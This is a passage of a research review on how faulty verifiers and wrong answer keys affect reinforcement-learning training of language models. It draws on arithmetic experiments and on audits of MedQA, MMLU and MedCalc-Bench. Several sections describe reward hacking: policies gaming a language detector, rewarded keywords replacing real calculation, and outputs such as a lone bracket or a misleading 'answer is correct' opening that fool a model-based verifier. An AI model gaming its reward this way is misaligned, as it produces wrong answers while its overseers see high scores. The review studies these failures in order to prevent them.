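The results for random errors broadly agree with *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), in which random noise of up to 20% lowered a code-writing model's performance by at most about one point. But with 50% false negatives, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when training ended, so "delay" may understate the effect.

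Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models found ways around them. The most extreme verifier rejected correct answers written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo kept writing in English but repeated words in a way that made the language detector misidentify the language. But Egashira and colleagues point out that a model can't learn anything useful in a domain where the verifier rejects every correct answer. A medical dataset has this problem if it requires a number when the right answer is "cannot be determined".

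Systematic false positives were far more damaging, and their initial frequency predicted the damage poorly, since they caused complete collapse even when they were very rare at the start. Youden's J predicts the direction of learning under random errors, but it would have ranked these systematic faults wrongly. At the start, it was near 1 for the verifier that led to collapse and near 0 for the one that rejected English.

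The plateaus are also less impressive than they look. Before training, Qwen already solved 53.3% of the problems when the researchers made its sampling less random, so much of its rise from 20.6% to 64.3% may reflect more consistent answers rather than better arithmetic.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

Each keyword guarantees a reward of 1, while an ordinary answer at first receives that reward only about 20% of the time. Answers with the keyword therefore have higher advantages on average, so they become more common. Once all four rollouts for a question contain the keyword, their rewards are equal and learning on that question stops.

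The difference lies in what each word brings with it. A model trained on "Certainly" opened with the word and then worked through the sum as usual, mostly correctly. Its arithmetic stopped improving when the keyword took over, but nothing pushed it to stop doing arithmetic. A model trained on "python" wrote a short program instead, followed by a block of supposed output containing an arbitrary number. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one such block gave about −33.05. The model could not run the code, so rewarding the word meant rewarding a habit that replaced the calculation. (Writing code had helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the spurious-reward experiments, so the same habit can be useful in one model and ruinous in another.)

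Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a pattern $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sampled answers that contain the pattern, and $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the advantages those answers would have under the perfect verifier. A positive value means that answers with the pattern tend to be better than the others in their group.

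Suppose a model produces four rollouts for each of two questions. On question A, two rollouts are correct, so correct answers have a true advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. On question B, only one is correct, so the correct answer has a true advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If "Certainly" appears in both correct answers to A and in one wrong answer to B, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 0.58)/3 = +0.47. If "python" appears in one wrong answer to A and two wrong answers to B, its conditional advantage is (−1 − 0.58 − 0.58)/3 = −0.72.

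To test the idea more widely, the researchers sampled 9,216 answers from OLMo and listed three-word phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained 51 models, each with a different phrase as the keyword. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
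| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, whether common or less common, because they spread along with correct answers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse, while rarer ones tended to die out before the model could exploit them. The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model trained on it ended up repeating the prompt without ever answering.

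This pattern is only a tendency. The researchers used phrases partly because single words followed it less consistently, and 18 of the runs hit a time limit before they finished. The result also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that fault had no effect on it. A developer would need to know what the model tends to write, as well as the verifier's faults, to predict the result.

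The effect also depended on how consistently the fault occurred. When "python" earned its undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word at all. One likely reason is that ordinary answers earn more reward than the keyword once they are right more than half the time. A scripted error in medical labels is fully consistent, so ordinary answers would not gain this advantage over it.

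### A one-sided error region

The verifier that accepted near misses treated overestimates and underestimates alike. Egashira and colleagues then halved its error region, keeping only the part above the true answer or only the part below it. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers, so it started with a lower false-positive rate, but the models ended up worse than with the symmetric region, especially OLMo, which collapsed.

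The researchers suggest that a one-sided region pushes the model steadily towards overestimation or underestimation. To see why this is plausible, suppose the true answer is 80 and the model's answers are spread evenly within 4 of some central value. If the verifier accepts anything from 72 to 88, answers centred anywhere from 76 to 84 always earn the reward, so training doesn't favour the exact value. If it accepts only 80 to 88, answers centred on 80 earn the reward half the time and answers centred on 84 earn it every time, so training favours overestimation.

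Most existing methods for training medical models on numerical answers reward any result within a fixed margin of the reference, according to *MedCalc-R1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026). *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) allows 1% either way for laboratory, physical and dosage formulas, and Ye and colleagues allow 5%. Wang and colleagues warn that even small permitted deviations can matter when doctors set drug doses from creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function.

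None of these medical papers tested a one-sided band, so its effect on a medical model is an inference from the arithmetic results. A developer might accept overestimates of risk because missing a sick patient seems worse than raising a false alarm. The arithmetic results imply that the model could then learn to overestimate risk for patients in general while still earning a nearly perfect verifier reward. Similarly, a band that accepted overestimates of a dose could teach a model to recommend doses that are too high.

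A biased label can produce the same effect without anyone choosing a one-sided band. If the correct dose is 100 mg and the label is 5% too high, a tolerance of 5% around the label accepts anything from 99.75 to 110.25 mg. That band allows overdoses of up to about 10% and almost no underdoses. Wang and colleagues add a second reward that grows as the answer approaches the reference, which restores the incentive to be exact. With this biased label, however, that reward would push the model towards 105 mg.

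Medical bands are much narrower than the 10% and 100% regions in the main arithmetic runs, but they may still be unsafe. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, accepting near misses on both sides caused collapse at every margin the researchers tried except 0.01%. However, they counted every inexact sum as wrong, whereas a dose that is off by 1% is usually harmless.

The same relative margin can also be strict for small numbers and lax for large ones. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited a mathematics verifier with a relative tolerance of 0.01%. The verifier rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. The average acceptance rate of 16% did not reveal this threshold. With a tolerance of 5%, the threshold would be 20, so a LACE score of 11 would have to match exactly while a clinical score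 of 25 could be off by one.

### Alternating with a true verifier

Longer training doesn't fix a plateau or a collapse, so Egashira and colleagues used the perfect verifier on some steps and the faulty one on the rest. With the perfect verifier on one step in ten, runs that had plateaued were only delayed. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate, though a little more slowly, and recovered only when the perfect verifier was used on every second step.

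In most cases the models kept using the keyword but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which satisfied both verifiers. The faulty verifier then rewarded every answer, so the steps it scored had zero advantage, and all further learning came from the steps scored by the other verifier.

This remedy would be expensive in medicine. In a run of 500 steps with 64 questions each, using trustworthy answers on one step in ten requires 3,200 answered questions, and using them on one step in two requires 16,000. If physicians had to supply the answers, many projects could not afford even 3,200.

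Detecting and correcting these errors still requires some outside source of truth, however. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) considered a verifier that accepts every correct answer and perhaps some wrong ones, and proved that the training record would look the same whether or not any accepted answers were wrong. A monitor that uses only this record, even with all the answers, rewards and gradients, therefore cannot reliably detect the errors, and a correction based on it cannot be guaranteed to reduce them without also losing correct answers. Checking whether some of the accepted answers are correct removes this limit, and in the experiments such audits reduced accepted errors and raised accuracy. The proof assumes that the monitor has no information about correctness beyond the verifier's decisions, so it does not cover a developer who reads the answers and recognises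 nonsense, which is an informal audit.

### Faults that nobody planted

Real faults can be much less harmful. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about 105 per task). The original tests let some wrong programs through, which raised the training reward by 8.37 points. On new tasks, the models trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained with the larger set. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong programs, and these did not become more common over 400 training steps.

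One difference is that each of those weak tests belonged to a single task, while a keyword fault rewards the same behaviour everywhere. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated this factor with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. Their verifier accepted one wrong answer per problem, so its false-positive rate never changed, but they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. Under GRPO, this share fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, and rose by 66 points when all the problems had the same one. Rejecting an answer on one problem makes the model less likely to give it on others, while accepting it makes the model more likely to do so. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, so that learning on one problem couldn't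 affect the others, the pattern disappeared.

Li and colleagues also compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of errors. Removing the shared error left the model 8 points more accurate than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate. For medical labels, this suggests correcting a faulty formula that produces many wrong labels before correcting the same number of isolated typing errors. But the model had only about 100,000 parameters, and they offer the idea as a hypothesis about larger models.

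The arithmetic experiment also has limits. Egashira and colleagues chose the faults by hand and made them depend on the answer, while a medical fault often depends on the patient. In their false-positive runs, correct answers always earned the reward, whereas a LACE label that leaves out the emergency visits penalises the correct score. Decimal sums involve a single skill and have exact answers, unlike most clinical questions. However, the same three outcomes appeared in repeated runs with different random seeds and in a model of 32 billion parameters. There is less evidence from other settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 papers on verifier errors, found that 44 of the 46 that trained a model had used Qwen, mostly on mathematics.

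### When a more accurate verifier is easier to exploit

Choosing the verifier that makes the fewest mistakes on a test set can backfire, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. Rule-based verifiers for mathematics were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of unfamiliar notation. The researchers therefore had a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) recheck the answers the rules rejected, first without further training and then after training it for this task.

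The extra training improved the verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers it accepts). It also made the verifier easier to fool with a misleading opening, such as a claim that the answer is correct. The table compares the verifier before and after the extra training with two other verifiers. Precision and recall were measured on answers that the rules had rejected.

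| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Fooled by misleading openings | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untuned | 0.68 | 0.49 | 21.7% | No |
| Small model, tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% | Yes |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 22.1% | No |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | No |

Huang and colleagues used these verifiers to train Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the oracle. After about 450 steps with the tuned verifier, the training reward jumped while the oracle reward fell steeply. The policy was producing outputs such as a single opening bracket or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct. The best average score on six mathematics tests was 55.6% with the tuned verifier, 57.3% with the untuned verifier and 55.0% with rules alone. In a similar run on general science questions, the policy trained with the tuned verifier scored 35.9% on a graduate-level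 test, compared with 41.4% with rules alone and 36.4% before training.

Greater accuracy does not always bring this weakness, since the two most accurate verifiers in the table were not exploited during training. But accuracy on a fixed set of answers measures only the mistakes a verifier makes on answers of that kind, and this set did not include a lone bracket. xVerify-3B may be harder to fool because it gives a verdict directly, without first writing out reasoning that a misleading answer could steer. The untuned model accepted many nonsense answers when the researchers tested it directly, and they suspect that it escaped exploitation during training because the policy was too weak to find such answers.

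## Wrong answer keys in medical exam questions

Multiple-choice questions avoid most verifier faults because the verifier only has to compare one letter with another. A response cannot earn a reward with a lone bracket or a reassuring opening. But if the answer key lists the wrong letter, even a verifier that works perfectly will reward the wrong answer every time.

Much of the training and testing of medical models relies on two sets of exam questions. The English part of MedQA has 12,723 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA has more than 194,000 from Indian medical entrance exams. Both sets include training and test questions, and comparing a model's answer with the key can produce either a reward or a test score. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) packages 30 medical benchmarks with both uses in mind. Eight of them have separate training and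 test questions, so developers can use them directly for reinforcement learning.

### AlphaMed: training on answer keys alone

Earlier medical reasoning models usually began by imitating worked solutions from a stronger model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) skipped that stage in *Beyond Distillation* and trained AlphaMed from answer keys alone. They started from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The model reasons step by step and gives its answer as a boxed letter. The reward is 1 if the letter matches the key and 0 otherwise. Training ran for 300 steps of GRPO, with 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question.

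To choose the questions, the researchers had the untrained 8B model attempt each one five times, then sorted them into six levels by how many attempts matched the answer key. They took all 10,178 MedQA training questions and 1,500 MedMCQA questions from each level, for a total of 19,178. They left out PubMedQA, a set of yes/no questions about research abstracts, because adding it lowered average accuracy. A program had written PubMedQA's training questions and derived the answers from negations in the abstracts.

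| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7% | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.5% |
| MedMCQA | 56.2% | 64.5% | 72.5% | 75.1% |
| PubMedQA | 75.2% | 80.4% | 78.5% | 80.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical part | 58.7% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 79.6% |
| GPQA, medical part | 42.7% | 58.4% | 55.7% | 77.5% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.0% | 22.1% | 21.3% | 32.6% |

The last four tests were not part of the training data, so the gains go beyond learning the style of two exams. The keys probably supplied real information, since Llama models had gained almost nothing from spurious rewards in mathematics. But Liu, Wang and colleagues had no corrected keys to compare with, so these results can't show how much the wrong keys reduced performance.

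### Physicians recheck MedQA

The most thorough audit covers MedQA's 1,273 test questions. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) at Google recruited 18 US primary care physicians, and at least three reviewed each question. Reviewers first answered without seeing the key, choosing several options if several seemed right, and noted any missing information, such as a figure or a lab result. They then saw the key and could change their answers. If a reviewer's final answer still left out the keyed option, the researchers counted it as a vote that the key was wrong.

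Committees of three were repeatedly drawn from each question's reviewers, and a fault counted only if all three members agreed. On average, 3.8% of the questions lacked information, 2.9% had a wrong answer key and 0.7% had more than one right answer. These add up to 7.4%, more than twice the share with a wrong key.

Unanimity is a strict standard, and the researchers discarded up to 20.9% of the questions when a majority was enough. The physicians may also have deferred to the key. On average, two physicians' answers to a question overlapped by about 50% before they saw the key and by about 75% afterwards. Some had presumably missed the right answer and recognised it when they saw it, but others may have convinced themselves that a wrong answer was right. On the other hand, some of their objections may be mistaken, because they were primary care physicians judging questions from many specialties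 at about four minutes each.

Disagreement with the key is much more common on hard questions. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) used 319 MedQA questions, chosen so that GPT-4 had missed 80% of them according to the key. Two clinicians evaluated each of GPT-4's answers without seeing the key, and on 97 questions (30%) neither reached the keyed answer. This percentage can't be read as the key's error rate, because the clinicians may have got hard questions wrong, and some had trained in the UK, where practice can differ from what a US exam expects.

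### What the faults look like

Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, looked up the 63 MedQA test questions that OpenAI's o1 had missed in the commercial question bank they came from. Fourteen were missing a figure needed to answer them. One of these is about the mechanism behind a woman's burning sensation behind the breastbone. The original question included a chest scan showing scarred lungs, which points to a disease that also scars the oesophagus. MedQA has only the text, with no mention of a scan.

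Another 12 questions were ambiguous, and the question banks had since corrected them. In one, a three-month-old has a heart murmur, and the test-taker must choose the associated abnormality. The options include a chromosome 22 deletion and the mother's drinking during pregnancy, and the text did not give o1 enough information to choose between them. The current version adds that the baby's muscles spasm during a blood pressure measurement, which is a sign of the deletion, but MedQA still has the old wording.

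These 26 questions are only the flawed ones that o1 missed. If Saab and colleagues are right that 3.8% of the test set lacks information, that is about 48 questions, and o1 must have matched the key on many of them anyway. It may have guessed well or memorized the questions.

A plainly wrong key is easier to recognise. Medical students checking questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) found one that asked which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The key listed the glossopharyngeal nerve, but the right answer is the trigeminal, which was also among the options. (The question came from a set called MedExQA.)

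The rate of such errors varies widely by subject. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-annotate 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a general test that includes several medical subjects. They published the result as MMLU-Redux. The table gives the number of faulty questions per hundred.

| Subject | Wrong key | No correct option | Several correct options | Unclear question or options |
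|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 33 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Human aging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| College medicine | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Anatomy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Professional medicine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Medical genetics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the virology questions with wrong answer keys are easy, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the errors arose when somebody extracted the questions from a textbook. The errors were common enough to change the models' rankings. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on the full set of virology questions but tied for first on those without errors.

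### An audit by a language model

MedMCQA has no single maintained source to check its answer keys against, and the only recent audit that covers it used a language model as the reviewer. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and a smaller set called MedBullets. All twelve missed 107 questions, including 48 from MedMCQA and 12 from MedQA. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same answer instead of the keyed one. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 review 612 keys in two passes. In the review, an "alternative" flag appears to mean that another option was also defensible.

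| Questions | Reviewed | Wrong | Outdated | Alternative | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Questions that every model misses are therefore a good place to look for bad keys, but no physician confirmed the flags, and models trained on similar text can share a mistake. The last row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because finding no errors in 60 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5% among the 1,448 questions that all twelve models solved. If the models had all memorised a wrong key, that question would be in this group too. Memorisation is a real possibility because the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions from the answer options alone, though they may have inferred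 some of them.

### One question with a wrong key

Suppose the correct answer to a question is A. The policy chooses A 60% of the time, B 30%, and C and D 5% each, but the key lists B. Only B earns the reward, so the average reward is 0.30 and its standard deviation is √(0.30 × 0.70) = 0.458. Over many rollouts, the advantages are

$$\text{B: } \frac{1 - 0.30}{0.458} = +1.53 \qquad\qquad \text{A, C and D: } \frac{0 - 0.30}{0.458} = -0.65$$

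Training therefore makes B more likely and the others less likely. A suffers most, because it accounts for 60 of every 70 unrewarded rollouts.

Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, leads to the same conclusion. The correct answer never earns the reward, so the true-positive rate is 0. Three quarters of the wrong answers are B, which the key marks as correct, so the false-positive rate is 0.75 and J = 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. Rad and colleagues treated the error rates as fixed, but here the false-positive rate rises during training as B replaces C and D, and J approaches −1.

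Now suppose that 7 of 100 questions are like this one and the other 93 have perfect keys. The unweighted average is

$$\frac{93 \times 1 + 7 \times (-0.75)}{100} = 0.88$$

If the errors were random, a verifier with J = 0.88 would hardly slow learning. With these keys, 93 of the 100 questions train the model toward the right answer and seven toward a wrong one, but the average J doesn't show this. At the 2.9% error rate that Saab and colleagues found, the average would be 0.95, which looks even safer.

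The other faults affect the reward differently. If A and B are both acceptable but the key lists only B, a third of the model's acceptable answers earn the reward (0.30 out of 0.90) and no wrong answer does, so J is +0.33. The model shifts from A to B and becomes more confident in B than a physician would be, which is a much milder harm.

If a question's figure is missing, the clinically correct answer may be "cannot be determined", which isn't among the options. Training then rewards a guess that matches the key, which makes the model more confident in that guess, and gives no reward for pointing out the missing figure. Liu, Liu and Wright found that neither o1 nor o3-mini mentioned a problem with any of the 26 flawed questions, while the newer GPT-5.2 Pro flagged six. They didn't test whether training on exam keys makes models less likely to report flaws.

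### Why wrong keys are usually learnable

Wrong keys in exam questions are usually active, meaning that the policy sometimes produces the keyed answer, because the model sees all the options and the wrong ones are written to tempt a half-informed candidate. In the example, B appears in at least one of eight rollouts 94% of the time. Even an option with a probability of 5% appears in about a third of groups of eight. Without the list of options, the model would have to come up with the wrong answer itself. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that hiding the options cut average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%, so models rely on them to reach the keyed answer.

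A model that rarely chooses B is partly protected, because most groups of rollouts contain no B. But when one of eight rollouts chooses B, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65.

AlphaMed's method of choosing questions may have increased the share of active wrong keys. An active wrong key is likely to match the untrained model's answer once or twice in five attempts. The researchers grouped questions into difficulty levels by number of matches and sampled each level equally. Questions with exactly one match therefore make up a sixth of the MedMCQA questions in AlphaMed's training set, compared with 5.5% of MedMCQA itself. Accuracy on MedQA and MedMCQA peaked before the researchers added the two hardest levels, then fell. Wrong keys could explain the fall, but accuracy on MedXpertQA kept rising as they added the same questions, which suggests that difficulty was the main cause.

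### When the damage spreads

An isolated wrong key can have more effect when a model trains on the same data repeatedly. AlphaMed trained for 300 steps of 64 questions, a total of 19,200, which is almost exactly one pass through its data, so each wrong key was used about once. In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B model on about 5,000 MedQA questions for 20 passes and gave 10 of a possible 12 points for matching the key. A wrong key in that set could reward the same wrong option on each of the 20 passes.

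Even then, the model may only memorise the answer to that one question. Nothing else in medicine depends on the glossopharyngeal nerve controlling chewing, and the model is still rewarded for choosing the correct nerve on other anatomy questions. Gema and colleagues found a possible sign of such memorisation in law and formal logic, where models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. This is hard to explain unless the models had seen the answers before. No medical experiment seems to have tested whether errors in exam keys stay isolated, so the idea that they do is an inference from the work on mathematics.

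An outdated guideline, such as the old methadone conversion, is more dangerous than an isolated error because it can make many answer keys wrong in the same way. If ten exam questions follow the old rule, a model that learns the rule matches all ten keys and can apply it to new patients.

Nobody has a good count of outdated answers. Saab and colleagues gave them as a reason for their audit but did not report them separately, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only three among 612 keys. Both methods could easily miss them, since a reviewer who learned the old rule will find nothing wrong with the key. The number should also grow over time, because MedQA dates from 2020 and its questions stay the same while guidelines change.

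The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the harm. A third of the virology keys in MMLU are wrong, but if a text-extraction fault introduced the errors at random, they contain no medical rule for a model to learn. A few outdated answers that are consistent with each other could do more harm.

Differences in medical practice between countries can make an answer key wrong, just as outdated rules can. AlphaMed was trained on American and Indian exams together, and where practice differs, a key that is right for one country would teach the model the wrong answer for the other.

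### The missing experiment

How much wrong exam keys harm a medical model in training is unknown, because no published study appears to have compared a model retrained on corrected keys with one trained on the originals. In the closest work, Ye and colleagues corrected labels for clinical calculations and used MedQA only to see whether the benefit carried over to exam questions.

Expense is one likely reason. Saab and colleagues' physicians took an average of 255 seconds per question. At that pace, reviewing each of the 10,178 MedQA training questions three times would take about 2,160 hours. Two cheaper options would be to start with the questions that strong models consistently miss, or to copy the corrections that the question banks have already made, although the second isn't available for MedMCQA.

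The experiment would also need corrected test keys. If 2.9% of the MedQA test keys are wrong, a model that always gave the clinically correct answer would score at most about 97%. A model trained on corrected answers could even score lower on the original key than one trained on the uncorrected answers, because it would lose points for answering those questions correctly.

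## The MedCalc-Bench audit and its effect on test scores

MedCalc-Bench is the benchmark of clinical calculations behind the Glasgow and methadone examples above. Most of its labels come from a pipeline in which language models read patient notes and scripts compute the scores. Errors in these labels are easier to trace to the step that caused them than errors in medical exams, where people write the answer keys. Ye and colleagues audited the whole MedCalc-Bench test set and estimate that more than a quarter of its labels are wrong.

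### Building the benchmark

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) covers 55 calculators that are popular on MDCalc, a website where doctors look up scores and formulas. Nineteen add up points for the criteria a patient meets, as the LACE score does. The other 36 are equations, such as those that estimate kidney function. Each item has a patient note, a question asking for one score, a label and a worked explanation. The dataset has 1,047 test items and 10,053 training items.

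Most of the notes come from a collection of 180,000 public ones, largely published case reports. The pipeline had three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 looked for 32 common measurements in each note, then judged whether the patient met the conditions for using a given calculator.
2. GPT-4 extracted the values that the calculator needs. The researchers kept a note if it contained all the numerical values and at least half of the values overall.
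3. A script for each calculator turned the values into a score and an explanation.

For the test set, this produced usable notes for only 34 calculators. For the other 21, the researchers filled templates with random values or had clinicians write the notes.

Medical professionals checked and corrected the extracted values in MedCalc-Bench's test set, but not in its training set. *MEDIC* (2024), a suite of medical evaluations, reuses the items and calls the test set manually verified. But the check Khandekar and colleagues describe covered the extracted values, and a faulty script can still compute a wrong score from correct values.

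Extraction was also error-prone. The paper's example of the first step contains two misreadings. The note, about a young man with hepatitis, doesn't mention his blood pressure, but GPT-3.5 recorded a systolic pressure of 110 mm Hg, apparently taken from his pulse of 110. It also recorded his bilirubin, a blood test of liver function, as 0.34 centimetres, which is the thickness of his gallbladder wall. GPT-4 read the shortlisted notes again, so these errors may not have reached a label.

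### A misread value

One that did reach a label concerns a 58-year-old man with diabetes whose blood had become dangerously acidic. The question asks for his albumin-corrected anion gap. The anion gap is the difference between certain positive and negative ions in the blood, and a high value suggests that acids are building up. Albumin, a blood protein, accounts for part of the normal gap, so the formula adjusts for it:

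$$\text{corrected gap} = (\text{sodium} - \text{chloride} - \text{bicarbonate}) + 2.5 \times (4 - \text{albumin})$$

The man's sodium was 136, his chloride 101 and his bicarbonate 5, which gives an uncorrected anion gap of 30, far above normal. The note doesn't report his albumin, and GPT-4 apparently used his haemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL instead. A normal albumin is about 4 g/dL, and an albumin of 17.1 is physiologically impossible. The correction became 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −32.75, so the label is 30 − 32.75 = −2.75.

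The clinically correct answer is "cannot be determined", and a doctor who assumed a normal albumin would get 30. A label like this would probably have no effect in training, because a model would rarely answer −2.75, but every competent model loses a point on it in a test.

### A faulty script

The Glasgow Coma Scale adds an eye score of 1 to 4, a verbal score of 1 to 5 and a motor score of 1 to 6. The benchmark's script counts one of these components twice. If that component is the verbal score, a patient with scores of 2, 2 and 4 would get a total of 10, which doctors class as a moderate head injury, instead of the correct 8, which is severe. A total of 10 looks plausible, unlike an anion gap of −2.75.

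The haemoglobin error affects one patient, but the error in the Glasgow script can recur in any of the test set's 20 Glasgow notes. Checking the extracted values would not reveal the script error, because those values are correct.

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, used several language models to help compare all 55 scripts with their clinical sources, and corrected more than 20 errors. One error was in the script for the Charlson index, which adds points for chronic illnesses. The script looked up the misspelled term "liver_diease", so it gave no liver points to any patient with liver disease.

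The table lists some of the faults, with the number of items in the original release that use each calculator. Each fault affects only some of these items. The spelling mistake, for example, does not change the result for a patient with a healthy liver.

| Calculator | Fault | Test items | Training items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow Coma Scale | Counts one component twice | 20 | 0 |
| Charlson index | Drops the points for liver disease | 20 | 0 |
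| APACHE II (intensive care) | Drops the points for chronic illness | 20 | 0 |
| SIRS (severe inflammation) | Omits one white-cell criterion | 20 | 252 |
| Opioid conversion | Multiplies fentanyl patches by 0.13 instead of 2.4 | 20 | 80 |
| CKD-EPI (kidney function) | Uses 0.7 instead of 0.9 as a constant for men | up to 20 | 519 |

The first three faults could distort test scores but not training on the benchmark's own training set, which has no questions on those calculators. The last three could distort both. In the kidney equation, 0.7 is the constant for women. Using it for men lowers the result by 26% when creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL, which would teach a model to underestimate men's kidney function. The fentanyl factor makes the patch's contribution to the opioid dose about 18 times too small. But Krohn-Grimberghe examined the code in 2026, so some of these faults may not have been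 present when Khandekar and colleagues computed the original labels.

The templates can add errors of their own. The code behind the opioid notes records fentanyl doses in micrograms, but one of the three sample notes in the paper describes a patient taking 30 mg of buccal fentanyl. A model that read this note literally would calculate a fentanyl contribution 1,000 times that in a label based on micrograms.

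### A question the note cannot answer

Sometimes the extraction and the script both work, but the question doesn't suit the patient. High blood sugar draws water into the blood and dilutes its sodium, so doctors use a formula to estimate what the sodium would be at a normal sugar level. One test item asks for this correction in a woman whose blood sugar was dangerously low, at 33 mg/dL. The script computed 141 + 0.024 × (33 − 100) = 139.392, which became the label.

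The benchmark accepts answers within 5% for equations of this kind, so a model would pass if it repeated her measured sodium of 141 but fail if it pointed out that the correction doesn't apply. Ye and colleagues propose keeping such items but labeling them "cannot be determined", so that models can get credit for declining to answer.

In other cases, the answer depends on which visit the question refers to. Krohn-Grimberghe describes a 51-year-old man whose creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. The first value gives a creatinine clearance of 60.6 mL/min, the second 30.3. The benchmark's answer uses the emergency value, but the language model GLM-4.7 used the outpatient one. Khandekar and colleagues meant to use the first day of admission, but they acknowledge that it can be hard to identify in a note that covers several visits.

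### The three-phase audit

Ye and colleagues first had five copies of a language-model agent review every test item. The agents saw the note, the question, the label and the values GPT-4 had extracted, and they could search the web. The researchers counted a label as a likely error if at least four of the five agents judged it suspicious. Labels for 279 items (26.6%), across 40 of the 55 calculators, met this threshold. A physician on the team then chose seven flagged items from their own specialty and agreed with the agents on all seven. This agreement is encouraging but weak support, because the physician had read the agents' criticisms first.

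In the second phase, five agents saw only the note and the question, because seeing the existing label might influence them. They worked out the answer using web search and code, and could reply "unknown". If at least four agreed, their answer became the new label. Three were enough if a fourth agent's answer was close to theirs.

The procedure gave new labels to 887 of the 1,047 items. For 220 of these, the new label differed from the original by more than 5%, and for another 66 it was "cannot be determined". That makes 286 disputed labels, or 27.3% of the whole test set. Ye and colleagues describe this as a minimum, because they counted none of the 160 unresolved items as wrong.

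In the third phase, physicians calculated the answers to 50 of the 286 disputed items themselves. Their answers agreed with the new label on 37 items (74%) and with the original on 10 (20%). At least three matched neither label.

The researchers chose these 50 items from the ones where the two labels disagreed, so the 20% figure applies only to disputed labels, not to all of MedCalc-Bench. It still provides a check on the estimate of 27.3%. If the sample is typical, about 80% of the 286 disputed labels, or 229, are wrong by a physician's standard. That is 22% of the test set, with a range of roughly 18% to 24% because the sample is small. Any errors among the other 761 items would add to this. "At least 27.3%" is therefore a little too confident, since it assumes that the original label is wrong whenever the agents disagree with it.

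Ye and colleagues also estimate that the average relative error across the whole test set is 19.8% for the original labels and at most 9.3% for the new ones. They assume that the two sets of labels agree on all 761 undisputed items, but 160 of those items have no new label, so the 9.3% figure is less certain than it looks.

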